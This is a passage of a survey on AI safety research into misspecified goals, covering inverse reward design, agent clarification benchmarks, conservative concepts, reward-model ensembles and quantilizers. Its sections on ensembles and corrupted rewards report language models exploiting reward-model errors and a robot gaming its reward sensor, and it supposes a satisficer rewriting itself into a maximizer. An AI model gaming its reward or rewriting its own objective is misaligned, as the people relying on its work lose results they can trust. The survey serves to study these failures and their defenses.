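The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A route through one square of lava takes four steps and a detour takes six. If the robot considers lava weights of −5, 0 and 5, the short route is worth 1, 6 or 11, while the detour is always worth 4. A robot that maximizes the average reward takes the short route, which averages 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

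"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that treated the stated reward as evidence about the intended one entered lava less often than robots that took it literally. The result also held in a more realistic version, where the robot received 50 numerical readings per square, none of which was a lava detector. The task became much harder for every method when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

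The inference can make a robot too cautious. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that a robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, but theirs does not ask any. The opposite failure occurs if none of the weights the robot considers comes close to the designer's real preferences. For example, if the robot described terrain only by color values, there might be no set of weights that penalized lava and accepted everything else.

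Two follow-ups relaxed parts of the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment and combines them as independent evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the system can do approximate probabilistic inference over the possible true rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as an approximation of a true reward that the agent does not know.

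Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their robot as one that "knows-what-it-knows", but they cite neither Li and colleagues nor MIRI's 2016 agenda. They take the problem of side effects from *Concrete Problems*.

### Clarifying questions from language models

Users of language models mostly state their goals in ordinary sentences, which often leave something out. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agent spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. It could have avoided the wasted work by asking one question at the start.

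This agent could know every figure in the company's accounts and still not know which quarters the user meant. Only the user can resolve that kind of ambiguity. If the agent doesn't know last quarter's revenue, it should look the figure up, or abstain if it can't find it, and the user may not know the figure either. A model could therefore be good at admitting when it doesn't know a fact and bad at noticing unclear instructions. For factual questions, Gulati and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that language models have only a limited ability to assess their own uncertainty. The 2026 studies below concern instructions, so they don't show how well current models abstain when they don't know a fact.

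Earlier benchmarks tested clarification mainly in short exchanges, where a question is only a small interruption. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied long tasks by deleting information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from complete instructions. They ran agents on the results to see which deletions mattered, and kept 285 incomplete tasks. On one set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 had solved every complete version at least once in three tries. It solved 44.7% when one piece of information was missing, and 68.4% when information was missing but it could ask a simulated user questions. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 60.5%, and recovered to 73.7% with questions. Both models started at 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these models could solve, but the drops are a fair measure of the effect of the missing information.

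Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can be more harmful than leaving information out. Agents often make a confident wrong guess when the instruction mentions "the file" without saying which, but they may notice that something is missing and ask when it mentions no file at all. Like the brightness rule, the wrong guess fits everything the agent has seen.

Models differ greatly in how often they ask for clarification. Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on office tasks that all lacked some information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is debatable because every task was incomplete, although agents could sometimes work out the missing information themselves.

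The models that did ask questions tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. To measure the effect of delay, Gulati and colleagues ran a separate experiment on tool-use tasks, in which they supplied the missing information at set points. When the goal was unclear, supplying the information after 10% of the work raised the rate of success within three tries from 40% to 78%, close to the 80% that agents achieved with complete instructions. Supplying it halfway through raised the rate only to 44%. Details about inputs, such as which data source to use, remained useful for longer.

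*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each ran in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. Across 20,160 runs, the study checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the intended constraints. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. Instead, Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer by substituting results from the same system when it was given complete instructions.

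| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
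| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped much more with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, which fits Pu and colleagues' observation that gaps are easier to notice than vague phrases. The last row is the most relevant to misspecified goals, because the instructions look complete but omit something the user cares about. Agents finished these tasks as often as ever but broke the unstated constraints nearly every time.

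The zero in that row is partly a product of the design, since agents could hardly obey rules they had not been told and could not learn by asking. The estimate in the last column is more informative. A fully informed agent succeeds about 76% of the time, so a gain of only 3.2 points suggests that agents asked a question in roughly 4% of these runs. They could complete the task without the missing constraint, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

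How often an agent asks also depends on the harness, the software around the model. On the incomplete tasks, agents in one harness asked in an average of 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The harness made more difference than the choice of model. A test of how well a model detects ambiguity may therefore give different results in different harnesses.

Training can make models better at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set. An agent that always asked would score perfectly on that measure, but this one also judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, including those where the instruction was already clear. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer. It matched GPT-5's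 score of 36.80% while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Additional questions often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

These studies grew out of practical work on agents that run for a long time with little supervision. Huang and colleagues do not cite MIRI's agenda, though Gulati and colleagues cite Plaut and colleagues' theoretical result that agents that ask too rarely risk catastrophe. The benchmark makers create each ambiguity by removing or blurring part of a complete instruction, so the benchmarks can test only for omissions their makers know about. The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' tests has the deleted text, but a real user who never thought of a constraint will not have an answer ready and may not recognize the question as important.

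## Learning conservative concepts that exclude strange cases

A system with a conservative concept depends less on asking people questions, because the concept keeps it close to examples they have already approved.

Taylor and colleagues explain the idea with a system that makes screwdrivers. It learns what a screwdriver is from detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept tiny screwdrivers, and the system will make those if they are cheaper. A tiny screwdriver is an edge case because it formally satisfies the concept but is unlike the examples that defined it. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. This excludes every edge case, but the system cannot copy any of those screwdrivers as precisely as they were scanned, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all. A conservative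 concept should be simple enough to cover new screwdrivers and narrow enough to leave out the tiny ones.

### A worked example with numbers

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment, gives a smaller example. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

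| Rule | Numbers it accepts from 1 to 100 | New numbers among them | Largest number it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 50 | 46 | None, since there is always a larger one |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0 | 19 |

If a system has to produce the largest number in the category, the first rule leads it to numbers like 9^999, which are odd but otherwise unlike the examples. With any of the other rules, it stops at 19, which the person has approved. The last rule accepts no new numbers, so it fails when the system has to produce one.

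The two middle rules are both simple and conservative. Arbital's definition requires a simple boundary that accepts as few cases as possible, but it does not specify how much extra complexity to allow for a narrower one. This matters if the person was thinking of prime numbers. A system that uses "odd, from 3 to 19" and looks for the number with the most divisors will choose 15, which has four divisors and is not prime.

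### Burritos, causes and plans

Arbital applies the idea to what it calls the burrito problem. A system sees five burritos and five other objects, and then has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the ten objects is poisonous, the simplest rule that fits them need not exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still accept one containing ricin. If they added that too, it might accept one containing radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the designers would not have to think of every poison. They would only need example burritos that happen not to be poisonous, because a narrow concept should exclude burritos that differ from these in unusual ways.

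Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even if one is poisonous. Arbital therefore argues that the system should draw the concept's boundary around the objects that caused its sensor readings, not around the readings. This requires a model of the world that includes the ingredients. Taylor and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their screwdriver example by assuming complete scans, and say that designers would also have to solve the problem of environmental goals if observations were partial.

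Conservatism can apply to a system's methods as well as its products. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines to assemble one, because burritos normally come from kitchens. In another of Arbital's examples, a system watches human players run in a video game and then has to move a box across a room. Although it can fly, it carries the box along the ground as the players would.

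Sometimes an unusual step is better for other reasons. For instance, assembling the burrito with a nanomachine might have fewer side effects than any other plan. The system could then flag that step and wait for the user to check it. Arbital treats flagging unusual steps as a separate task from finding a plan with few of them. Either could back up an impact measure. If a loophole in the measure allowed a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars, the plan would still include steps like taking stars apart, which no approved plan had ever contained.

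Arbital does not claim that conservatism makes a system safe by itself. One early proposal for alignment was to train a system on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. The simplest concept of a smile might lead the system to fill the world with molecular smiley faces. A conservative concept might accept only smiles on real people who feel pleasure, but a conservative planner could produce these by giving people heroin, because the drug already exists and its effect is known. This outcome would be closer to what the designers wanted, but still terrible.

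### The comparison with an ordinary classifier

Readers of the Arbital page asked whether a conservative concept was just a simple classifier that avoids false positives (cases it wrongly accepts). Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so this description doesn't explain how to do it. In his view, the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. The system would then lack the information to work out what they meant, and could reduce the risk of a mistake only by staying very close to the positive examples.

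A later comment proposed a formula for the ordinary classifier, with a heavy penalty on false positives. Training would minimize

100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity)

where λ sets the importance of simplicity. The number example shows why this is not enough if the rates come from the training data. All four rules classify the seven known numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero and only complexity remains. The formula selects "odd", the simplest rule, and would do so even with a penalty of a million in place of 100. To produce a conservative concept, the penalty would have to cover cases that nobody has labeled, for example by counting how many numbers a rule accepts. The same commenter suggested that any real difference between the two ideas would have to come from ambiguity detection and KWIK learning.

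In another comment, Christiano (2016) proposed that the system instead keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and make the object that is most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like one. In the number example, suppose the system gives "odd" a probability of 90%, "odd, from 3 to 19" 6%, "prime, from 3 to 19" 3% and the bare list 1%. Then 101 has a 90% chance of belonging to the category, 15 has 96% and 7 has 99%. If the system has to produce a new number, it will choose 7, 11 or 17, because the narrower rules, though improbable, break the tie among odd numbers.

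Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches always agree. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative examples are stale ones, the most probable burrito might be one with no trace of staleness, or something even further along the same scale. This would happen if none of the system's hypotheses included the possibility that a burrito could be too fresh. The system might also learn a model of the people who label burritos, and then present a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is a burrito. Yudkowsky allowed that a system with enough hypotheses might be conservative anyway. But he thought building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far beyond human ability.

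Three days later, Christiano (2016) argued that designers with a good enough judge could leave conservatism to the learning algorithm. The judge would be a process that can determine, given enough time, whether an object is a burrito. A system rewarded by the judge does best by making things that are definitely burritos, so if that concept is easy to learn, the system should learn it without special help. Christiano felt hopeless about the case without a judge, where designers rely on the system to extend the concept from examples in the intended way. Yudkowsky had the opposite intuition, that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos would be much simpler than building a judge that nobody could tamper with and that recognized poisons unknown to its builders.

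Christiano answered that the crux was how powerful the judge had to be. If the judge needed to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker, it could check 1% of the burritos and use 50 times as many resources on each check as the maker used on each burrito, which would increase the total resources used by only half. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but was not certain, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge succeed the biggest open problem for his approach.

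### The agenda's candidate methods

We could try to make a screwdriver by training a classifier on the scans and building whatever object it accepts with the most confidence, but Taylor and colleagues explain that this obvious approach tends to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier confidently gets wrong. A classifier learns to reject only the kinds of negative examples it has seen. If the 10,000 other objects are things like spoons and lamps, they provide no evidence about tiny screwdrivers, and a search for the highest confidence can easily find such a case.

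Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with correct labels. Taylor and colleagues saw two problems with this. People may struggle to label very weird objects correctly, and networks still have other adversarial examples after training on many of them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from human behavior, also learns a simple separation between good and bad cases by default, and maximizing the learned reward pushes the system toward edge cases.

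Generative adversarial models use two networks, one to make new objects and one to tell them apart from the real examples. A screwdriver that passes this test should be an ordinary one. But detecting a difference is often much easier than avoiding it. If the system does not have the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, the second network can reject every screwdriver the system makes, however good.

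A fourth method would ignore such details. It would use dimensionality reduction to compress each example into a few important features, then make objects that match the examples only on those features. A common tool for this is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and reconstruct it. Taylor and colleagues warned that the autoencoder could have its own adversarial examples, strange objects that match the real examples on every feature it measures. Anomaly detection, which looks for inputs unlike the rest of the data, might catch some of these objects. Taylor and colleagues suggested combining the two methods and testing where the combination fails.

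They also suggested using the methods for detecting ambiguity to define the concept as everything that is unambiguously positive. The result depends on which rules the system considers. In the number example, the four rules agree only on 3, 5, 13 and 19, so requiring agreement limits the concept to those numbers and the system can never make anything new. Designers would have to remove rules that merely memorize the examples, which again raises the question of how simple a rule should be. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative concepts" are a single natural idea.

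### Pessimistic predictions for new designs

Engineers face a version of the screwdriver problem when they use machine learning to design proteins or robots. They have a set of past designs with measured scores and want a new design that scores higher. Experiments may be too expensive or dangerous to run during the search, so they train a network to predict scores and search for the design with the highest prediction. The search often finds designs whose scores the network greatly overestimates.

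Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the network pessimistic about the designs that a search is likely to find. Training repeats these steps:

1. Start from a known design and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's prediction.
2. Lower the prediction for the design reached this way.
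3. Raise the predictions for the known designs, so that the network does not come to underrate everything.
4. Fit the predictions for the known designs to their measured scores.

If *f(x)* is the predicted score of a design *x* and *y* is its measured score, the network minimizes

½ × average of (*f(x)* − *y*)² over known designs + α × (average *f* over designs found by search − average *f* over known designs)

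The first part is ordinary training. The second penalizes the network for rating designs found by its own search above the known designs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is too small, the network still overrates strange designs, and if it is too large, the search stays within the known designs. In practice the algorithm adjusts α to keep the difference between the two averages below a fixed limit.

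Trabucco and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, including the design of superconducting materials, DNA sequences and robot bodies. They generated 128 designs with each method and recorded the true score of the best one. On a scale that combined all the tasks, their method averaged 0.985 and the next best averaged 0.852. Their method and one rival were each among the best on four tasks. The benefit was clearest where ordinary search went badly wrong. For the body of a four-legged robot called Ant, the best known design scored 0.565, but the best design found by ordinary search on an ordinary network scored only 0.293.

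Pessimism led to worse results on other tasks. For one set of DNA sequences, the conservative method reached 0.945 and ordinary search reached 0.977. The median superconductor proposed by the conservative method scored 0.386, compared with 0.476 for ordinary search, so caution ruled out good designs there.

Trabucco and colleagues also prove that if α is large enough, the network's predictions for the designs the search finds are, on average, no higher than their true scores. The network may still overrate individual designs. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly and that the network follows a simplified theory of training. The proof also covers only searches about as long as those in training, which is why the final search uses the same 50 steps. In experiments with longer searches, the conservative method stayed stable while ordinary search soon got worse.

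This work does not cite MIRI's agenda, and it solves a narrower problem. It assumes that the measured score is what the engineers want and that errors arise only because the network has not seen enough designs. If a burrito's score measured only taste, a tasty but poisonous burrito could deserve a high score, and a perfectly pessimistic prediction would not rule it out.

### Pessimism about untried actions

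Trabucco and colleagues adapted their penalty from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), in which a system learns how to act from records of past behavior, without trying any actions itself. For each action in each situation, the system estimates the total reward it will receive from then on, called the action's value, or *Q*. Standard methods prefer the action with the highest *Q*, which is often one that nobody tried and that the system overrates. A system that could act would try it and correct the estimate. Without that feedback, the error spreads, because the value of each action depends on the estimated values of the actions that follow.

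Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual training. One version is

α × (log of the sum of exp *Q* over all actions − average *Q* over recorded actions)

The actions with the highest estimated values dominate the first term. Suppose a situation has one recorded action with an estimated value of 5 and one untried action with an estimated value of 9. The penalty pushes the untried action's estimate down with 98% of its full force and pushes the recorded action's estimate up with the same force. Once the untried action's estimate is 4 points below the recorded action's, the force falls to about 2%. The method therefore acts mainly on untried actions with high estimates and mostly ignores those the system would not choose anyway.

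Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the system's overall behavior does not exceed its true value, except with a chosen probability of error. As with the designs, the bound holds for an average over actions, not for each action. They report that their method often earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods, especially when the records mixed several kinds of behavior.

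*Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) applies the penalty to teams of agents that learn several tasks from recorded data. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the method's excessive pessimism by estimating values from longer stretches of recorded behavior instead of single steps. This keeps the estimates closer to the value of the recorded behavior. They also claim a guarantee that the system does at least as well as whoever produced the records.

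### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on human judgments of answers, then use its scores in place of further judgments. Optimizing a language model for high scores can produce bad answers that the reward model overrates. The result is over-optimization, in which the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores. Suppose the models score a strange answer 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and an ordinary answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2.

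| Rule | Strange answer | Ordinary answer | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.0 | 2.8 | Strange |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 2.0 | Ordinary |
| Average minus half the variance | −1.6 | 2.72 | Ordinary |

A single model that overrates an answer can raise the average. Using the lowest score protects against this as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models.

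Coste and colleagues measured the true quality of answers with a much larger reward model, which was cheaper than using people. This larger model also supplied the training labels, and in some tests the researchers reversed 25% of those labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. In the simplest form of search, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the true quality of the final answers by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimization, but the two conservative rules did not.

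Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely, was a harder test. The conservative rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent over-optimization, and a penalty that large made the answers noticeably worse.

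Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human judgments. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network (one trained on general text but not yet on human judgments) would share its mistakes, so they pretrained five networks with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

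On a summarization task, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size used in the ensembles beat the language model's usual ones 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. In these tests, averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, and taking the lowest score worked worse than the alternatives.

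Training with reinforcement learning still led the model to exploit errors that all the reward models shared. In a test of helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, compared with roughly half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers so far from the human data that every reward model extrapolated in the same mistaken way.

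Most later work on ensembles tries to reduce the computation they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three output layers and finds that it performs about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges several specialized parts into a single reward model. It also cites earlier work finding that ensembles of small trainable additions to a network resist over-optimization better than ensembles of output layers. Sharing most of a network saves computation but removes the separate pretraining that made Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles more diverse.

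Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues started from the practical observation that language models exploit reward models, and neither group cites MIRI's agenda. Taking the lowest score from several reward models still resembles the agenda's suggestion to accept only unambiguous positives, since an answer does well only if every model scores it highly. It also fails in the same way when all the models are wrong.

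### Strong search within a conservative concept

Arbital raises a general objection to conservatism. Even a simple, narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases, and a powerful search for the best case could find them. The number example is a harmless version of this. The rule "odd, from 3 to 19" excludes almost every number, but a search for the number with the most divisors picks 15, which the person might reject.

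Evidence from reward models supports the objection. Conservative scores held up when a language model chose the best of 12,500 answers, but over-optimization returned when reinforcement learning pushed further. The long lists and vague summaries were not dangerous, and the models were small. Still, the results show that search can turn a slight preference shared by the reward models into a large change in behavior, without any sign of disagreement among them.

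The amount of search matters even if harmful cases are very rare. Suppose that one in a million of the objects a concept accepts is harmful, and that harmful objects score highest. If a system compares 1,000 randomly chosen accepted objects and takes the best, it has about a 0.1% chance of picking a harmful one. If it compares a million, the chance is about 63%.

Arbital offers two possible remedies. The system could flag unusual cases for a user to check, but the user would have to recognize the danger. Or the definition of "conservative" could treat a case as exceptional if it is the only accepted one with the special property the search is looking for. This would catch 15, the only number on its list with four divisors. But a search for the largest number would lead to 19, and the system would flag it because no other number on the list is the largest, even though the person had already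 approved it. Arbital mentions the related difficulty that any event the system plans is special simply because the system planned it.

How serious the objection is depends on how capable a system the designers have in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Google DeepMind plan that includes uncertainty estimation as a supporting technique. The plan's methods need to work only for systems that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable ones. MIRI's agenda set a stricter standard, which a conservative concept could meet only if it contained no harmful cases at all or if something else limited the search.

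## Choosing a good enough action instead of the best one

Mild optimization limits an agent's search for plans. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that should paint one car pink and then stop. The difficulty is defining "good enough" so that it excludes extreme plans.

### Satisficing

An obvious first attempt is to cap the score. The agent gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so further pink cars add nothing to its score. But like the sandwich robot in Taylor's talk, the agent can try to make success more certain, here by painting more cars in case the first one isn't really pink. If using a little more energy always makes success a little more certain, the agent will use all the energy it can get.

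Satisficing sets a threshold on the expected score and accepts any plan that reaches it. Suppose a factory's operators want at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of at least 99.9%. An ordinary production run might meet this standard, but so would a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and satisficing gives the agent no reason to prefer the ordinary run.

A satisficer may also build a maximizer. If it can rewrite its own code, replacing itself with a maximizer is probably an acceptable plan, since a maximizer would easily reach the threshold. Arbital adds that strong optimization can enter without a complete rewrite, at any of the many steps in the agent's reasoning where taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one.

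### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed a different rule in a paper on quantilizers that MIRI announced before the 2016 agenda appeared. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions that its designers trust to be safe on average, such as the probability that a person in the same situation would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction.

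Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the rule formally. Let *D(a)* be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. The quantilizer takes *a* with probability

*Q(a)* = *D(a)* / *q* if *a* scores above the threshold, and 0 if it scores below

An action exactly at the threshold gets the remaining probability. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that the base distribution allows.

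MIRI gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, whose objective function ignores the possibility of a crash. The numbers below are invented. The base distribution imitates human investors, and *q* is 0.1.

| Action | Expected profit | Imitation | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy bonds | 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Hold an index fund | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
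| Buy shares that look cheap | 8 | 15% | 50% | 0% |
| Trade on months of research | 12 | 4.9% | 49% | 0% |
| Trade in a way that crashes the market | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The quantilizer earns 10.9 on average, about twice imitation's 5.3. It causes a crash 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for imitation and 100% for the maximizer.

This tenfold increase is the most that *q* = 0.1 allows. By definition, *Q(a)* is never more than *D(a)*/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution. Let *c(a)* be the harm that action *a* does and that the objective function leaves out, where *c(a)* is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is then

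sum of *Q(a)c(a)* ≤ sum of (*D(a)*/*q*) *c(a)* = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

The result is useful for a misspecified goal because the designers don't have to know what the harm is, only trust that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause it. A person trying to reduce cancer rates would hardly ever spread another fatal disease to do it, so a quantilizer based on people's actions is unlikely to do so either, even if that plan scores well.

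### The adversarial assumption

Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy in a pessimistic setting, where the designers know only that the hidden harm is never negative and averages at most *k* under the base distribution. In this setting, an adversary who knows the agent's strategy may choose any harm function within these limits.

The adversary maximizes expected harm by putting all the harm on the action whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor, *t*. The agent's expected harm is then *t* × *k*. A maximizer that always takes an action with a base probability of one in a million has a *t* of one million. The only protection is to keep the factor low for every action. If *t* can be at most 1/*q*, the agent gets the highest expected score by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows and giving the rest none, which is what a quantilizer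 does.

Carey points out that other ways of combining imitation with optimization can lack any such guarantee. For example, an agent might always take the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior. If its actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has a base probability of zero. The adversary can then make the chosen action arbitrarily harmful without changing the average harm under the base distribution.

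A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is a more important part of Taylor's work than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. The theorem applies when designers can specify a safe policy but know almost nothing else about the harm. Designers who know more, such as which trades could crash a market, may do better by ruling out those trades directly.

### What the bound allows

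Suppose one base action in a million causes a catastrophe and *q* is 0.01. The risk of catastrophe is then at most one in 10,000 for each choice. Over 1,000 independent choices, it could reach 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%, compared with 0.1% for imitation.

The same limit applies to success. If one base action in 10,000 solves the task, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will solve it at most 1% of the time, because its top 1% contains 99 other actions for every one that works. To solve the task reliably, the designers would have to lower *q* to 0.0001, which raises the bound on the probability of catastrophe to 1% per choice. Quantilizing therefore works best on tasks that people already solve fairly often but not as well as the designers would like.

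The bound is much weaker for tasks with many steps. Quantilizing one step at *q* = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any action, but over 20 steps the probability of a particular sequence can double 20 times, a factor of 1,048,576. If the base distribution leads to catastrophe once in a million attempts, this bound guarantees nothing. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

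The designers could instead quantilize once, over complete plans, so that *q* = 0.5 only doubles the risk of the whole task. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ranking them one by one soon becomes impossible. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a more efficient method for environments with a finite number of situations. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing there is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

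### Quantilizing with a faulty reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn from rewards that may be wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper calls a situation corrupt if the reward the agent observes there differs from the true one.

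They first prove that some assumption about the corruption is necessary. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking a cake. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

Their quantilizer visits every situation, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. Unlike Taylor's quantilizer, it doesn't use a base distribution of human actions. It relies on corrupt situations being rare and situations with high true rewards being common, so that a random choice among the attractive ones will probably avoid the corrupt ones. If the agent can stay wherever it likes and a share *x* of situations are corrupt, choosing δ well limits its average loss per step to

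1 − (1 − √*x*)²

on a scale from 0 to 1. With 0.1% of situations corrupt, this is about 0.06. Agents that maximize the observed reward can lose nearly everything under the same conditions.

Adding randomness to an ordinary agent does not give the same protection. Some standard agents usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. If many actions lead to the corrupt situation, random actions will mostly lead there too.

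Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizer on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Different versions of the grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method for maximizing the observed reward, and softmax is a more random version of it.

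| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer's results varied greatly between runs. With four goal tiles, the standard deviations were between 0.32 and 0.39, because runs that settled on a goal tile earned about 0.9 per step and runs that settled on the corrupt tile earned nothing. Quantilizing makes a bad outcome less likely, but a given run can still settle on one.

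The results with a single goal tile are worse than expected from the rule alone. Choosing between the goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability would earn 0.45 on average, but the quantilizer with δ = 0.8 earned only 0.05. Since no tile gave a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, all three thresholds should have allowed the same tiles, so the differences between their results probably come from how the agents learned. The grid also didn't satisfy the assumption behind the bound, because most of its tiles gave very little reward.

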